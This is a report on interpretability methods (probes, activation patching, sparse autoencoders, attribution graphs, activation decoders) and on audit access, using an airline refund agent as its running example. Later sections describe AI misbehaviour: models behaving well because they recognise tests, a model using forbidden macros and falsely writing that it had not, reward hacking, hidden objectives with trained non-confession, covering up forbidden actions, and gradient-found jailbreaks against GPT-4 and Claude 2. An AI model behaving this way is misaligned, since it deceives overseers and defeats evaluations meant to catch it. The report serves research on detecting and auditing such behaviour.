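Disabling either $h_2$ or $h_3$ alone changes no answer, because the other unit still brings the last output down to zero. Someone who tested one unit at a time, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, would conclude that neither unit matters. But disabling both makes the network detect whether at least one input is on.

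An engineer looking for the smallest set of units that works would find two, $h_1$ with $h_2$ and $h_1$ with $h_3$. Each pair gives the correct output for all four inputs without the remaining unit.

She would also have to decide how the two units in a pair work together. Suppose she counts a unit as on when its value is above zero. In the log both units are off, both are on, or only $h_1$ is on. The case where only the other unit is on never occurs. There are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for combining two units, and two of them fit the log:

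- "Yes if $h_1$ is on and the other unit is off."
- "Yes if exactly one of the two units is on."

Two possible pairs and two possible rules give her four explanations of a three-unit network, and all four fit its complete log.

An intervention rules out half of them. If she forces $h_1$ to zero while the other unit is on, the output is negative, meaning no. The "exactly one" rule predicts yes, so it is wrong. But no test will show which of $h_2$ and $h_3$ is the real mechanism, because both do the same job. In a larger network with ten jobs, each done by either of two interchangeable units, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small sets of units that could each be taken for the mechanism.

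The problem extends beyond toy examples with a duplicate unit. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and co-authors showed in 2025 that many different algorithms can fit the same neural network.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The passenger's lawyer may only need to know that the false voucher note caused the refusal, and rival explanations of the model's internals could all include that fact. It matters more to an engineer, because if she repairs one unit without knowing about its copy, the fault will remain. In this example, she could avoid the problem by reporting that either unit is sufficient, which is more accurate than naming one.

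### A translation that can make anything fit

To test a plain-English explanation against a log, researchers need a way to translate between terms such as "flight cancelled" and the log's numbers. If that translation is complicated enough, almost any explanation can pass the test.

Sutter and colleagues examined a widely used test. Suppose the proposed explanation is that the agent first works out whether the airline cancelled the flight, then decides about the refund. An engineer takes two conversations, one with a cancelled flight and one without. She uses the translation to find the part of the activations that represents "cancelled", copies that part from one conversation into the other, and checks whether the agent answers as the explanation predicts. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions over many such swaps.

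The paper proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm that gives the right answers can get a perfect score on any network that meets five conditions. The key condition is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the activations identify the input. A complicated enough translation can work out the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm predicts, and insert whatever activations will produce that answer. Because the translation does all the computation, the score gives no information about the network.

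The other conditions are fairly mild for language models. They include that each layer can lead to every possible output and that the network does the task correctly.

The small network with two units doesn't meet the fingerprint condition. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so no translation can recover which input was on, and we can rule out any explanation in which the network retains this information. Large language models seem to lose very little information about their input, which makes them more vulnerable to the problem.

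The experiments went further than the proof. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed explanation was that the model tracks the order of the names and uses it to choose one. With a complicated translation, this explanation scored 100% even on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

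Simpler translations gave more believable results. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which detect patterns that add up, the score on the largest model rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task and came close to perfect only once training was complete. This is a good reason to prefer simple translations, but the paper does not call it proof. Even the linear ones sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

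Testing on new material also helps. When the researchers fitted a translation using one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that what they learn will work elsewhere. A certifier who reads that an explanation of the refund agent scored 98% should therefore ask how complicated the translation was and whether the test used conversations unlike those used to fit it.

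### How hard it is to find the responsible part

A *circuit* is a set of units that connects a network's input to its output. A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the network's answer without the other units. In the small network, $h_1$ is sufficient for the first three inputs but not for the fourth. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit *local* if it has to work only for particular inputs, and *global* if it has to work for all inputs. An engineer who tests a circuit on a few hundred conversations and trusts it on every conversation treats a local result as a global one.

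A short explanation requires a small circuit. Trying every set of units would find the smallest one, but a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ sets, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A practical search would need a faster method, if one exists.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is *NP-complete*, even for a single input. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no method can do this for every network in a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The global version, which covers all inputs, belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help in general, and neither does keeping the network shallow.

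Even a search limited to very small circuits is impractical if it has to check every candidate. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 units out of 1,000, and checking them at a billion per second would take about eight million years. An ideal algorithm's running time would grow steeply only with the size of the circuit, so searching a big network would take little longer than searching a small one. Adolfi and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists for this problem unless two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], turn out to be the same.

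### What changed in October 2026

Results like these are only as strong as the assumptions behind them. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted a famous assumption in this area, the exponential time hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports that OpenAI verified its proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

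Refuting the exponential time hypothesis does not overturn the circuit results, which generally assume that P ≠ NP or that FPT and W[1] differ. The hypothesis was a stronger claim that implied both assumptions, so its refutation removes one reason to believe them but disproves neither. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but still not fast in the sense above, so P versus NP remains open, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains.

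The algorithm could still be useful for finding circuits. The local version of the search can be translated into a logic problem, but the resulting problem may be much larger. Suppose a problem with $m$ variables takes $2^{\sqrt{m}}$ steps, and a 300-unit network translates into 90,000 variables. The square root of 90,000 is 300, so the search would take $2^{300}$ steps, the same as before. OpenAI also cautions that practical improvements will take significant further research, according to Asianet Newsable.

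### Settling for less than the smallest circuit

The hardness results concern the worst case and cover a simple type of network without attention. They are relevant to transformers, which contain networks of this type, but trained models could have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't. Duplicate units would give a search more circuits to find, but would also leave more rival explanations to choose from.

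An engineer can also settle for a sufficient circuit that may include units that play no part. She could remove units one at a time until the answer changes, and then put the last one back. The remaining circuit is sufficient, and she knows that it needs the unit she put back. In the three-unit network, removing $h_2$ changes nothing and then removing $h_3$ changes the answer, so she would end up with $h_1$ and $h_3$. This takes at most one round of tests per unit, or 300 rounds for 300 units. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding such a circuit for given inputs is tractable, and so is finding units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another.

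That may be enough for a repair. The airline needs to find a change that stops the agent from wrongly refusing refunds without causing other trouble. It doesn't need to prove that no smaller circuit exists.

### Which obstacles better methods could remove

Some of these obstacles will remain however good the tools become, but most of them leave room for progress.

| Obstacle | What no method can change | What better methods could do |
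|---|---|---|
| Untested inputs | A log contains nothing about inputs that nobody ran | Choose more revealing inputs |
| Correlation | Observation alone can't separate a cause from a bystander that always changes with it | Change values on purpose, including several at once |
| Shared units | If patterns cancel out, the facts are no longer in those units (although later layers can't get them from there either) | Find the patterns, if concepts have fixed ones |
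| Several explanations | Tests can't separate explanations that make all the same predictions | Rule out those that differ, and report interchangeable parts together |
| Flexible translation | With no limit on the translation, a perfect score means nothing | Limit the translation in advance and test it on new inputs |
| Size of the search | If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds the smallest circuit in every network | Work well on typical networks, or find circuits that are useful but not the smallest |

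The first two obstacles are much worse for someone who has only the log. An engineer with the weights can run the missing inputs and change $h_2$ to see what happens. The passenger's lawyer can do neither, even with a perfect copy of every activation, without access to the model.

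## How far can current tools turn internal records into explanations?

Current tools can often show that a model's activations contain a particular piece of information, and they can sometimes show that the information affected an answer. No tool can yet explain a whole conversation as long as the passenger's. An engineer who has the refund agent's weights and can replay the conversation has five main kinds of tool to choose from:

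| Tool | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Tests whether activations contain one chosen fact | Activations from one layer, for many labelled conversations |
| Activation patching | Tests whether swapping some activations changes the answer | Activations from two matched runs, and a model she can alter as it runs |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into features that people can try to name | Activations from one layer, for a huge amount of text |
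| Attribution graph | Traces which features led to one particular token | Features at every layer, the attention weights and the model |
| Plain-language decoder | Turns an activation into words | One activation at a time, and a decoder trained for that model |

### Probes: is the information there?

The airline's engineers could use a probe to find out whether the agent had worked out that a customer was entitled to a refund:

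1. Staff mark the customer in each of 2,000 past conversations as entitled or not entitled under the policy.
2. The engineers replay the conversations and save the activations after one layer, at the last token before the agent's reply.
3. They fit the probe to 1,500 of the conversations.
4. They test it on the other 500.

The usual probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results:

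$$P(\text{entitled}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For a model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, the saved activations take up only about 28 MB.

The probe is an inexpensive way to help engineers divide up their work. Suppose 40 of the agent's 74 failures in the supplier's test were wrong refusals, and the probe gives a high probability of "entitled" in 30 of them. In those 30, the model seems to have had the right fact available and refused anyway, so the engineers would look at how it makes the decision. In the other 10, they would look at how the model read the policy or the booking.

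But a probe can't show that the model used the fact. The probe may also have learned to detect something that correlates with the fact. If most of the entitled customers in the sample had cancelled flights, a probe that detects cancellations would score almost as well as one that detects entitlement. Testing the probe on customers who were entitled for some other reason would reveal this.

Probes can miss things too. In the invented two-unit layer from the previous section, the patterns for an angry customer, a basic fare and a cancelled flight add up to zero when all three are present. All three apply to the passenger whose case the airline is investigating, so a probe for anger would detect none.

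Despite this, probes are among the more practical tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect the signal with little enough compute to run in real time. An evaluator could use such a probe to pick out the test runs that most need human review. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it would be good for outsiders to repeat the result on their own models.

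### Patching: does the information affect the answer?

Activation patching copies some activations from one run of a model into another. To test whether the passenger's tone mattered, an engineer writes a polite version of her message with the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. She then does three runs:

1. She runs the polite version and saves its activations. The agent grants the refund with probability 0.80.
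2. She runs the original angry version. The probability is 0.20.
3. She runs the angry version again, but at one layer she overwrites the activations for the message with those from the polite run, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The probability is now 0.65.

The swap has restored most of the difference:

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.20} = 75\%$$

She can map where the tone has its effect by repeating the third run for each layer and token. For a 61-layer model and an 80-token message, that takes 4,880 runs.

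Where she makes the swap matters. If she overwrites the last token's activations after the last layer, she will restore 100% of the difference in the next token but learn nothing, because the model computes the next token from those numbers alone. A swap can also fail because another part of the model does the same job, like the duplicate unit in the previous section. This comparison covers only tone. To test the false voucher note, she would need another pair of runs, one of them with a harmless note of the same length.

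A failed swap is hard to interpret even when researchers know what they are looking for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". By the end of that line, the models' activations already suggest that the next one will end in "rabbit". The researchers built an activation for "mouse" and swapped it in at the line break. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently wrote "mouse", but Claude Opus 4.6 continued as before.

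A gentler method, *steering*, adds a pattern to the existing activations instead of replacing them. It changed Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time, with some odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may matter most at a different layer in Opus 4.6, or be spread over several tokens. The airline's engineer should therefore be cautious about concluding from one failed swap that tone played no part.

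### Sparse autoencoders: what is in there?

Probes and patching both require somebody to have a suspicion first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to list what an activation contains without being told what to look for. It is a small network that turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

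Training adjusts the $W$s and $b$s to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example "customer is angry", or ask a language model to name it.

The penalty can produce the wrong features. Suppose an angry customer has a basic fare. An SAE with separate features for anger and basic fares has to activate both, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, while an SAE with one feature for "angry customer on a basic fare" incurs only $\lambda$. Training can therefore favour the merged feature, and an engineer who searches for anger will find it split across several features.

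A feature's name can also make its meaning seem neater than it is. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layperson's guide to the field, describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God". It could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection. Different teams mapping the same model also reported different features.

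In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the ones they had trained on. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which worked very well and took little compute. As a result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, researchers on a related project were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs", and the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong simpler method for comparison. The result is more convincing because these researchers had wanted SAEs to do better.

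*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs also yield plausible features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and that the usual automatic scores for how interpretable features are do not separate these models from trained ones. This can happen because even an untrained model gives the token "refund" its own list of numbers, so some combination of activations will be high whenever a text mentions refunds. The label "mentions of refunds" would accurately describe the text, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model learned to do anything with the information.

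The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and report both scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines, so the doubt remained a year later.

SAEs haven't either. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. That could suit the airline, which cares more about how the agent interpreted a message as a whole than about each of its 80 tokens. The May edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether turning the feature up or down will change the model's behaviour.

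SAEs are probably best for finding things nobody thought to look for. Once the engineers have a specific suspicion, the evidence favours a probe.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that engineers may often not need a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, describes the claim and the argument that followed. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward step, and its poles are its positive and negative values. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata found that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Cammarata thinks researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units.

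Some people at OpenAI considered this a historic discovery, while several interpretability researchers were much less excited. Mowshowitz considers the work important but points out that the apparent jump from 1.7% of neurons being interpretable to 90% is misleading because the two figures aren't comparable.

If the result holds up, it reduces one obstacle described in the previous section, that a single unit can represent several concepts. An engineer could look up what a neuron in the refund agent represents, but she would still have to find out which of the many active neurons changed the answer.

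### Attribution graphs: how did one thing lead to another?

An attribution graph tries to show the chain of steps from the input to one output token. Researchers first build a more readable stand-in for the model, in which features like those of an SAE replace the feed-forward steps. They run the prompt, hold the attention weights fixed, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They remove the weak links, group similar features, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the real model.

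A very simplified piece of such a graph for the refund agent might look like this, with positive numbers pushing towards a refusal:

| Feature | Its value | Strength of its link to "refuse" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fare | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Airline cancelled the flight | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Customer is angry | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The total is 0.4, so the agent refuses. Without the anger, the total would be −0.2 and the agent would pay. The airline wants this kind of answer, with a cause, its size, and a prediction of what will happen if an engineer suppresses that cause.

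The graph can mislead because the stand-in only approximates the model. With the attention weights held fixed, the graph can show that information came from the policy page but not why the model attended to that page. Removing weak links may also discard many small causes that matter together.

Such graphs showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, but in 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying on only about a quarter of prompts. Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. In the passenger's 5,000-token conversation, an engineer could study the moment when the agent commits to refusing, but she would need another way to choose that moment and to guess which parts of the conversation were relevant.

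### Putting activations into words

Newer tools give a quicker first look. The *Jacobian lens*, for example, translates an activation from the middle of a model into words. It estimates how a small change in that activation would affect what the model computes later, and averages this over many positions in many texts. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but Anthropic asks readers to treat this work as preliminary.

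The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produces whole sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, inserted where a token would normally go, and writes a short description.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and trains the reconstructor to rebuild it better.

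The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

Guessing the average activation every time gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their decoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A decoder can have an FVE of 0.7 and still make false claims about the input, because its training doesn't directly reward truth. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. Given a text about Korean royal records, for example, one decoder named a historical source that the text never mentions. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. If the decoder's descriptions of the refund conversation repeatedly mentioned a suspicion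 that the customer was lying, that would be worth following up. If a single description mentioned a $150 voucher accepted in March, the engineer should assume that this detail was made up until she found it in the log.

The method has helped researchers diagnose at least one real problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of the model's activations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers suspected bad training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

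In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The decoder's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before the tool replied. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem and that they outweighed the tool's result. A refund agent that ignored its booking lookup in favour of an earlier guess would leave a similar log, which would show the correct lookup and the wrong reply but not why they differed.

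The right way to use the decoder seems to be to generate ideas with it and then check them with a slower method. The decoder is a language model, so it might infer things that the activation does not contain, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, perhaps including a hidden trigger planted in training.

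With a decoder that answers questions, the airline could ask directly whether the customer's anger affected the reply. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such decoders, rewording a question changed the decoders' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. A decoder can also make up a plausible answer from the question itself.

The other limit is the amount of computation required. Training a decoder for Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small open model, took 16 high-end graphics chips a day and a half, not counting the preparatory stage. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of the passenger's conversation at one layer would produce about 2.5 million tokens of text.

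### Did the model behave well because it recognised the test?

The best-known use of these tools in a real evaluation was on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become good at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because the scenarios looked like tests. An airline would have the same worry if its AI agent handled every test refund perfectly, but all the test customers had the same obviously fake surname.

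Anthropic looked for patterns in the activations that represented being tested, then steered against them while the model retook the tests. This replaces the activation $h$ with $h - \alpha v$, where $v$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Misbehaviour became more frequent in some tests, so part of the perfect score had depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. Evaluators could not have learned this from the behaviour logs alone. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opens his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this work as one of the cases that influenced his thinking about the field.

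Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction can make it behave strangely, so researchers need to compare the result with steering in a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small experiment. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but had seen a note saying that even numbers earned a reward. Steering the model towards "even numbers earn a penalty" brought back odd numbers more effectively than random steering did.

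### What the 2026 system cards report

By 2026, the work reported in Anthropic's system cards (its model reports) had expanded from testing one suspicion to measuring test awareness more widely. During and after the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their decoder to 16 evaluations. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the decoder's description of any token presented the situation as a test.

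More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. For comparison, the decoder flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

Counting any one of 50 tokens makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If the procedure wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions, and did so independently, it would flag

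$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

of responses in which the model suspected nothing. The low figure for ordinary coding sessions suggests that the real error rate is far smaller. The measure can also miss cases. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the decoder found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand usually missed the relevant passage.

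The researchers couldn't check the decoder against the model's actual awareness of being tested, so they changed things that ought to affect that awareness. They rewrote exam-style questions as casual requests, for example from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. On all 11 evaluations they rewrote, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although some of the differences were too small to mean much. This supports using the measure to compare tests, but not reading 20% as a 20% chance that the model is aware of being tested.

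The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, found a more troubling case in a training run. The researchers had told the model not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a line to the code stating that it hadn't. The decoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though nothing in the model's own text did.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 scores internal evidence from 1 to 10. The forum user cheema (2026) describes the procedure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each automated audit, and a judge scores it. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

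| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for test awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that the model more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

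The forum post's main complaint is that the card includes little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. That is a fair criticism. A judge who links a readout to a choice is giving an opinion about what caused that choice, and the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows how to test such an opinion.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better in the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how a test will grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It also lists the three approaches OpenAI currently invests in: fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. All three look at behaviour, so readers of two companies' system cards may get quite different kinds of evidence.

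Even at Anthropic, internal evidence has not replaced behavioural evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### One leading team's change of plan

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into readable parts and working out how they interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted much of its effort to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause.

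Written reasoning may be getting less useful. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

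Lindsey has an interest in showing that the team's work is needed. But Lindsey's post also plays down the goal the team was best known for, and Google DeepMind's team had already turned towards practical problems in a similar way. Anyone writing a standard now shouldn't assume that a full, readable account of a model's computation will arrive soon. They could reasonably expect steady improvement in tools that answer narrower questions, such as whether the refund agent's activations contained the fact that the flight was cancelled.

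### What would make this evidence good enough for a standard?

A certifier who receives a probe's output or decoded activations needs to know how often the method is wrong. The best way to find out is to test it on models whose internals are already known.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites two benchmarks for interpretability methods: SAEBench, which compares SAEs, and RAVEL, which tests whether a method can separate different facts that a model represents about the same thing. For the refund agent, a test like RAVEL would check whether an engineer can change the model's record of the fare type without changing its record of who cancelled the flight. These benchmarks help researchers compare methods, but a good average score would not give a certifier the error rate for wrongly refused refunds.

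Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their decoders on questions with known answers. On one classification task, training raised the Opus 4.6 decoder's score from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tasks, so the scores aren't evidence that the decoder provides information beyond what is in the log. In a harder test, which used a model trained to have a hidden objective, decoders helped an automated auditor find the root cause, while SAEs did not.

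For the refund agent, a test laboratory could train 20 copies of the model and teach 10 of them to refuse angry customers more often. An analyst who didn't know which copies were faulty would then use the method to examine all 20. If the analyst correctly flagged 8 of the 10 faulty copies and wrongly flagged 1 of the 10 sound ones, the certifier would have estimates of two error rates. These would be rough, because 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 49% to 94%. Faults planted deliberately may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so the laboratory should plant several kinds, using different methods.

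The remaining requirement is to report failures. Suppose the supplier builds attribution graphs for 40 wrong refusals and, in line with the 2025 experience, gets a satisfying account of 10. A report of only those 10 would look like strong evidence that the supplier understands its agent. The certifier should also see the 30 that failed, the layers and tokens the engineers tried, the result of the same analysis on an untrained copy, and how well a simple probe did on the same cases. The engineers will have all of this by the end of the work, but it is easiest to record as they go, before they know which graphs will make sense.

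## How can outsiders get access to the internals and trust what they are shown?

Outsiders can usually examine the internals of a commercial AI model only if its developer lets them, although the European Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models since August 2026. Even with access, outsiders may be misled, because a developer could show an auditor genuine activations from the wrong model or a log that looks complete but is missing an entry. Methods that need fairly few resources can expose an altered log or a substituted model, but no method can recover an event that nobody recorded.

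### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Access | What an evaluator can do | What she could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Whether the agent refuses angry customers more often than polite ones |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as token probabilities | How close a refusal was to a tie |
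| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the developer's servers, without being able to copy the weights | Whether weakening an internal signal for anger reverses a refusal |
| White-box | Inspect, retrain and copy the model | The same, on her own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Whether the supplier trained the agent on conversations that rewarded refusals |

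Outside-the-box access does not require access to the model itself, and it often includes conversations with staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the non-public evidence it received consisted of existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

### The case against relying on queries

An auditor with black-box access has to guess which messages will cause trouble. She can't test the payment filter separately from the model. And if the supplier knows her questions in advance, it can train the agent to answer those correctly without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues make all three points about AI systems in general.

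An auditor with the model's weights can search for failures instead of guessing. Software can calculate the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each input number would move the output, and use it to adjust the input until the model fails. This is harder with text than with images because a word can't change by a small amount, but it works. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an openly available model and pasting the resulting text into the closed ones. An auditor who can retrain the model can also check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

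One argument by Casper and colleagues seems too strong to me. They argue that if an auditor's classifier can't predict from a model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, this is better evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than any number of sample conversations. But such a classifier is a probe, and probes can miss information that the activations contain, so I would want to see several kinds fail before I relied on the result.

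*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit. Black-box access works on any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system actually behaves. The last point matters for the refund agent because an auditor who studied only the bare model would never see the airline's $300 instruction.

### Do auditors with more access find more?

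*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment. Researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted *reward models* (programs that score answers during training) would rate highly, including things they rate highly by mistake, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Four teams then looked for problems in the model without knowing how it had been trained.

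Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. This seems to favour deeper access, but we can't tell whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the successful teams had both. The result also comes from one model, and only one team was limited to queries.

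In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison and got a different answer. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had 16 tries at each model with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

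| Tools the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings forced on the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and each uses a second model to write the varied prompts. White-box tools helped on some of the easier models. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker kind of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

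Internals may still be useful to auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues, but the agent sometimes underused the tool, couldn't separate the clue from the noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence. The best-performing tools require dictating the model's first words or making it write the user's next message, which a chat window doesn't allow. A contract that promises an auditor "black-box access" should specify whether it includes these abilities.

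Internals can also reveal information that a model doesn't disclose when asked directly. In an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model tells a user that it has no information about the user's gender while its activations carry a strong signal for "female". The paper's examples were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how often this works.

A newer experiment, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), planted flaws in medical models and had GPT-6 Astra look for them using only a calculator that could query each model. It also gave the auditor the weights, but only for two networks with no planted flaw, so it can test whether seeing weights leads to false alarms but not whether it helps an auditor find a real problem.

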